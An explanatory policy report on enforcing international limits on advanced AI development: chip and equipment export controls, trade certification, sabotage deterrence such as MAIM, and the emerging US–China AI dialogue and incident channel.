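China already has a large stock of chips and makes its own. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Whether it will reach that number is unconfirmed. Huawei had also obtained chip parts from TSMC through intermediaries before TSMC stopped the shipments. Gregory Allen, a researcher at CSIS, estimated that it got more than two million of these parts, enough for about a million 910Cs.

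A 910C nominally performs about four fifths as many operations per second as an H100. Working together at 40 per cent of full speed, 200,000 of them could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than three weeks. A run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about four hours. So even if every foreign supplier stopped selling to China, one year of Huawei's output at the 2025 level could break the treaty's limit many times over. Chip controls could slow China's progress and make it more expensive, but they could not hold China to the limits without its cooperation.

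According to MIRI's report, members would have to find existing chips as well as track new ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the world's total. In a country that stays out, members could not inspect those chips or force their owners to register them.

Controls on chipmaking equipment last longer. ASML has never sold its most advanced lithography machines to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not licensed the exports. Chinese factories use older machines that need more steps and waste more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of an advanced machine, which had not yet made a working chip, and that the government wanted it to make one by 2028. If the machine succeeds, members will lose much of this leverage. The controls might have contributed to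 that loss, since a country cut off from foreign equipment has a strong reason to develop its own.

China can retaliate too. In October 2025 it blocked exports from the Chinese factory of Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands, after the Dutch government took control of the company. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips, but European carmakers soon warned they would have to stop production, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. Under MIRI's draft, an embargo on ordinary advanced chips would expose members to much more retaliation of this kind.

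### If the United States stayed out

Treaty members could in theory use the chip supply chain against the United States if it stayed out. Nvidia depends on TSMC, and TSMC depends on ASML. If Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands joined the treaty, they could cut off most of the supply of new AI chips to American data centres.

This would be very hard for them because they depend on the United States for their security. Taiwan relies on American weapons and possible American help to deter a Chinese invasion. South Korea and Japan host tens of thousands of American troops and have neighbours with nuclear weapons. The Netherlands belongs to NATO. To risk losing American protection, any of these governments would have to see superintelligence as a more urgent threat than the one it already faces.

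The United States could also retaliate through the same supply chain. TSMC and its customers use American design software, and ASML's advanced machines depend on light sources made in California. American law already restricts some foreign products made with American technology. A chip embargo might therefore stop production everywhere, including in the countries that imposed it. American companies would still have their existing data centres and TSMC's factories in Arizona, although those factories would need foreign supplies.

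These countries would have more influence if they acted before a dispute began. For example, they could agree to sell chips and equipment only to buyers that report where they install them. The United States would find such a condition easier to accept than an embargo, and the commission would learn where new chips went. But American buyers could refuse the condition, and the suppliers would again have to decide whether to defy the United States, which protects them.

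### Certification and import bans

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes enforcing the rules through trade. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies or individual AI projects. To pass, a country would need national regulation that met the common minimum standards. Members would ban imports of any goods whose supply chain used AI from an uncertified country. They could also stop exporting AI chips to that country.

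This resembles Miotti's idea of a commission that checks whether each country has a proper licensing system, except that a failed check would have automatic consequences. If the commission withdrew a country's certificate, national import laws would apply without another vote on penalties. A member with a veto over penalties could not block this unless it could also veto certification decisions.

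Trager and colleagues suggest that members should eventually have to enforce these bans to keep their own certificates. Normally each country prefers to let others bear the cost of sanctions while it keeps trading, but this rule would reverse that preference. For example, if a country sells $10 billion of goods a year to an uncertified state and $100 billion to certified ones, breaking the ban would preserve the $10 billion but put the $100 billion at risk. A country could safely ignore the ban only if many others did so at the same time.

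A great power that stays out may buy more from some countries than the members do. A country that sells $80 billion to the outsider and $30 billion to members would be better off leaving the system. China, for example, is the largest trading partner of more than 100 countries. If some of them left, the members' market would shrink, and leaving would become more attractive to the rest.

The Financial Action Task Force, one of the models for this proposal, has the same limitation. It sets standards against money laundering and lists countries that fail to meet them, which makes foreign banks wary of doing business there. Many smaller countries have changed their laws to get off its lists. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist it despite Ukraine's repeated requests.

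The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most encouraging precedent for import bans. It restricted trade with non-parties in chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and every UN member had joined it by 2009. But companies had developed substitutes for the chemicals, and rich members paid poorer ones to switch. The treaty's parties also considered a ban on goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, and decided in 1993 that it was not feasible. Customs officers would find it even harder to identify goods that involved AI. A shirt looks the same whether or not an AI system planned its delivery, and almost every exported product may soon involve AI at some stage.

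A broad ban would thus come close to a complete trade embargo. A narrow one might cover only AI services and software, which would be easier to identify, but it would hurt the outsider less. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent, and China restricted exports of rare-earth minerals that American factories needed. Both governments reduced their tariffs within weeks. Members would probably do better to begin with a narrow ban that they could maintain for years.

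Trager and colleagues offer better inducements for small countries. The organisation could monitor companies for governments that lack the expertise, and it or another body could share safe AI technology. They also suggest that a small group of states could start before everyone agrees. But their system covers only civilian AI. They expected agreement on military AI to take longer and hoped civilian rules would provide useful experience. A government could therefore pass certification and still develop superintelligence in a military laboratory, so ControlAI's commission would need powers this system lacks.

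### The threat of sabotage

A state that can survive without foreign chips and markets might still give up a dangerous project if it expected other states to destroy the project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called this form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that a state bidding for AI dominance would face sabotage by its rivals, starting with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and escalating, if necessary, to strikes on its data centres. States with capable cyber forces or long-range weapons could make this threat.

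Article XII of MIRI's book draft would let members take "Protective Actions" against any state, including a non-party, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to develop superintelligence. These could include sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks. Outside emergencies, members would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. They would have to keep any attack proportionate and could not use it as an excuse to take territory.

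Under Article II, parties would assume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. The limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI's report estimates that OpenAI used about five times as much to train gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published in 2025. A company outside the treaty that trained a similar model could therefore expose its country to attack, although such an attack would be hard to defend as proportionate.

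The draft bases the right to attack on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and governments disagree about whether it permits attacks against future threats. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The bombing may not have helped in the longer term, since Iraq began a larger secret weapons programme afterwards. Inspectors discovered the programme's full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991.

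Deterrence also depends on good intelligence. MIRI's draft encourages but does not oblige members to help one another detect dangerous projects in non-party countries. Members could easily spot a large data centre but would struggle to tell what a training run there is for. Attacking too early may start a war over an ordinary commercial model, but waiting for better evidence may give the outsider time to finish the run and copy the model elsewhere.

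A threat to attack American or Chinese data centres might not be believable, because carrying it out could lead to nuclear war. Covert sabotage is less likely to do so, but it gives the target time to repair the damage and improve its defences. A threat against a small state is more believable, but members could usually restrain such a state with chip controls and sanctions anyway. ControlAI wants a coordinated response and fears unilateral imposition, so regular threats of attack would fit poorly with its plan.

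### Later designs for states outside the lead

Under the agreement in MIRI's 2025 report, the United States and China would be the first members of the executive council, which could later include other states with significant power or influence over AI. Most of the agreement's export controls and sanctions would then fall on weaker countries. These measures are strongest in this situation, because both great powers and the chip suppliers would be using them together. The report estimates that if the two powers stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

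The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's blueprint for multinational AI development starts from the opposite situation. It is written for "bridge powers", countries that have considerable AI talent and resources but trail the United States and China. If they pooled their talent and resources, they would depend less on American or Chinese models and could better resist pressure from either government. They could also make a more attractive offer to a country like Nigeria.

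The blueprint does not give its members a way to stop a great power. Their project would add another competitor to the race if it tried to catch up with the frontier, but if it obeyed strict limits, it would fall behind the outsider and become less useful as an alternative. Members could avoid some of this problem by concentrating on safety research and reliable narrow systems, although these would give them less bargaining power than a frontier model.

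*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes a system of international and national checks called Multi-Sovereign MAIM, which builds on both MAGIC and MAIM. Ordinary MAIM leaves enforcement mostly to a few powerful rivals, but Multi-Sovereign MAIM would let every participating country halt dangerous AI development anywhere in the world.

*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* argues that states should announce early what would make them intervene. A government that knows this threshold can avoid crossing it by accident, and other states have time to build the monitoring they need. Announcing a threshold in the middle of a crisis is more dangerous, because the target may already have crossed it and be unwilling to retreat. Early announcements can also backfire, because if a state crosses the threshold and nothing happens, nobody will believe the next warning.

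ASML probably gives the European governments that the proposal addresses their best non-military leverage, but it is subject to the American pressure described above. France and Britain also have nuclear weapons, but these are better suited to deterring attacks on their own territory than to stopping an American training run. The more countries can halt AI projects, the more likely it is that one will act on a mistake. If ten countries each had a 1 per cent chance a year of wrongly attacking a project, the chance of at least one such attack would be almost 10 per cent a year.

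### The diplomacy that exists

On 26 July 2025, at a conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. China suggested basing it in the city and presented it as a way to coordinate rules and give developing countries better access to AI. The proposal did not include a ban on superintelligence or compulsory inspections. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit that autumn. The organisation's current membership and powers are unconfirmed.

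Two months after Li's speech, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to impose centralised control of AI. Direct talks with China have since made more progress. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange is due by November. A day after the US announcement, China used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

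Governments can start an incident channel without agreeing on what to ban. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests that a common definition of an incident could include stolen model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, and serious loss of control. Governments would report incidents within about 72 hours. The article argues that international rules for aviation, nuclear safety and disease also grew out of narrow, practical measures. It is unconfirmed whether the new channel will use this definition or deadline.

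Nuclear safety only partly supports the argument. The Soviet Union told other governments about the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 only after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a convention requiring prompt warning of nuclear accidents that affect other countries. A similar duty for AI would help an honest government warn others, but if a government hid an AI accident, other countries might have nothing like fallout to detect.

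The existing talks and the later proposals could take over different parts of the three bodies' work:

| Initiative | Commission's work | Laboratory's work | Tribunal's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Could host talks on common standards | Could help share technology with developing countries | No court in the 2025 proposal |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Could exchange warnings and discuss limits | Could compare safety methods | Could clarify incidents, without a binding judgment |
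| Certification system of Trager and colleagues | Would certify national rules for civilian AI | Could share safe technology | Unconfirmed |
| Oxford blueprint | Would not regulate outsiders | Would develop AI jointly | Unconfirmed |
| *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* | Would monitor and halt dangerous development | Could use the shared computing facilities for research | Unconfirmed |

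The dialogue is the only one of these that the United States and China have both publicly agreed to join. Its participants could begin with tasks that need little trust, such as agreeing on how to count training computation or trying out equipment that checks how chips are used. China's proposed organisation could bring in developing countries that are outside the bilateral talks. Neither has any announced power to inspect data centres or any agreed penalty for a government that ignores a warning.
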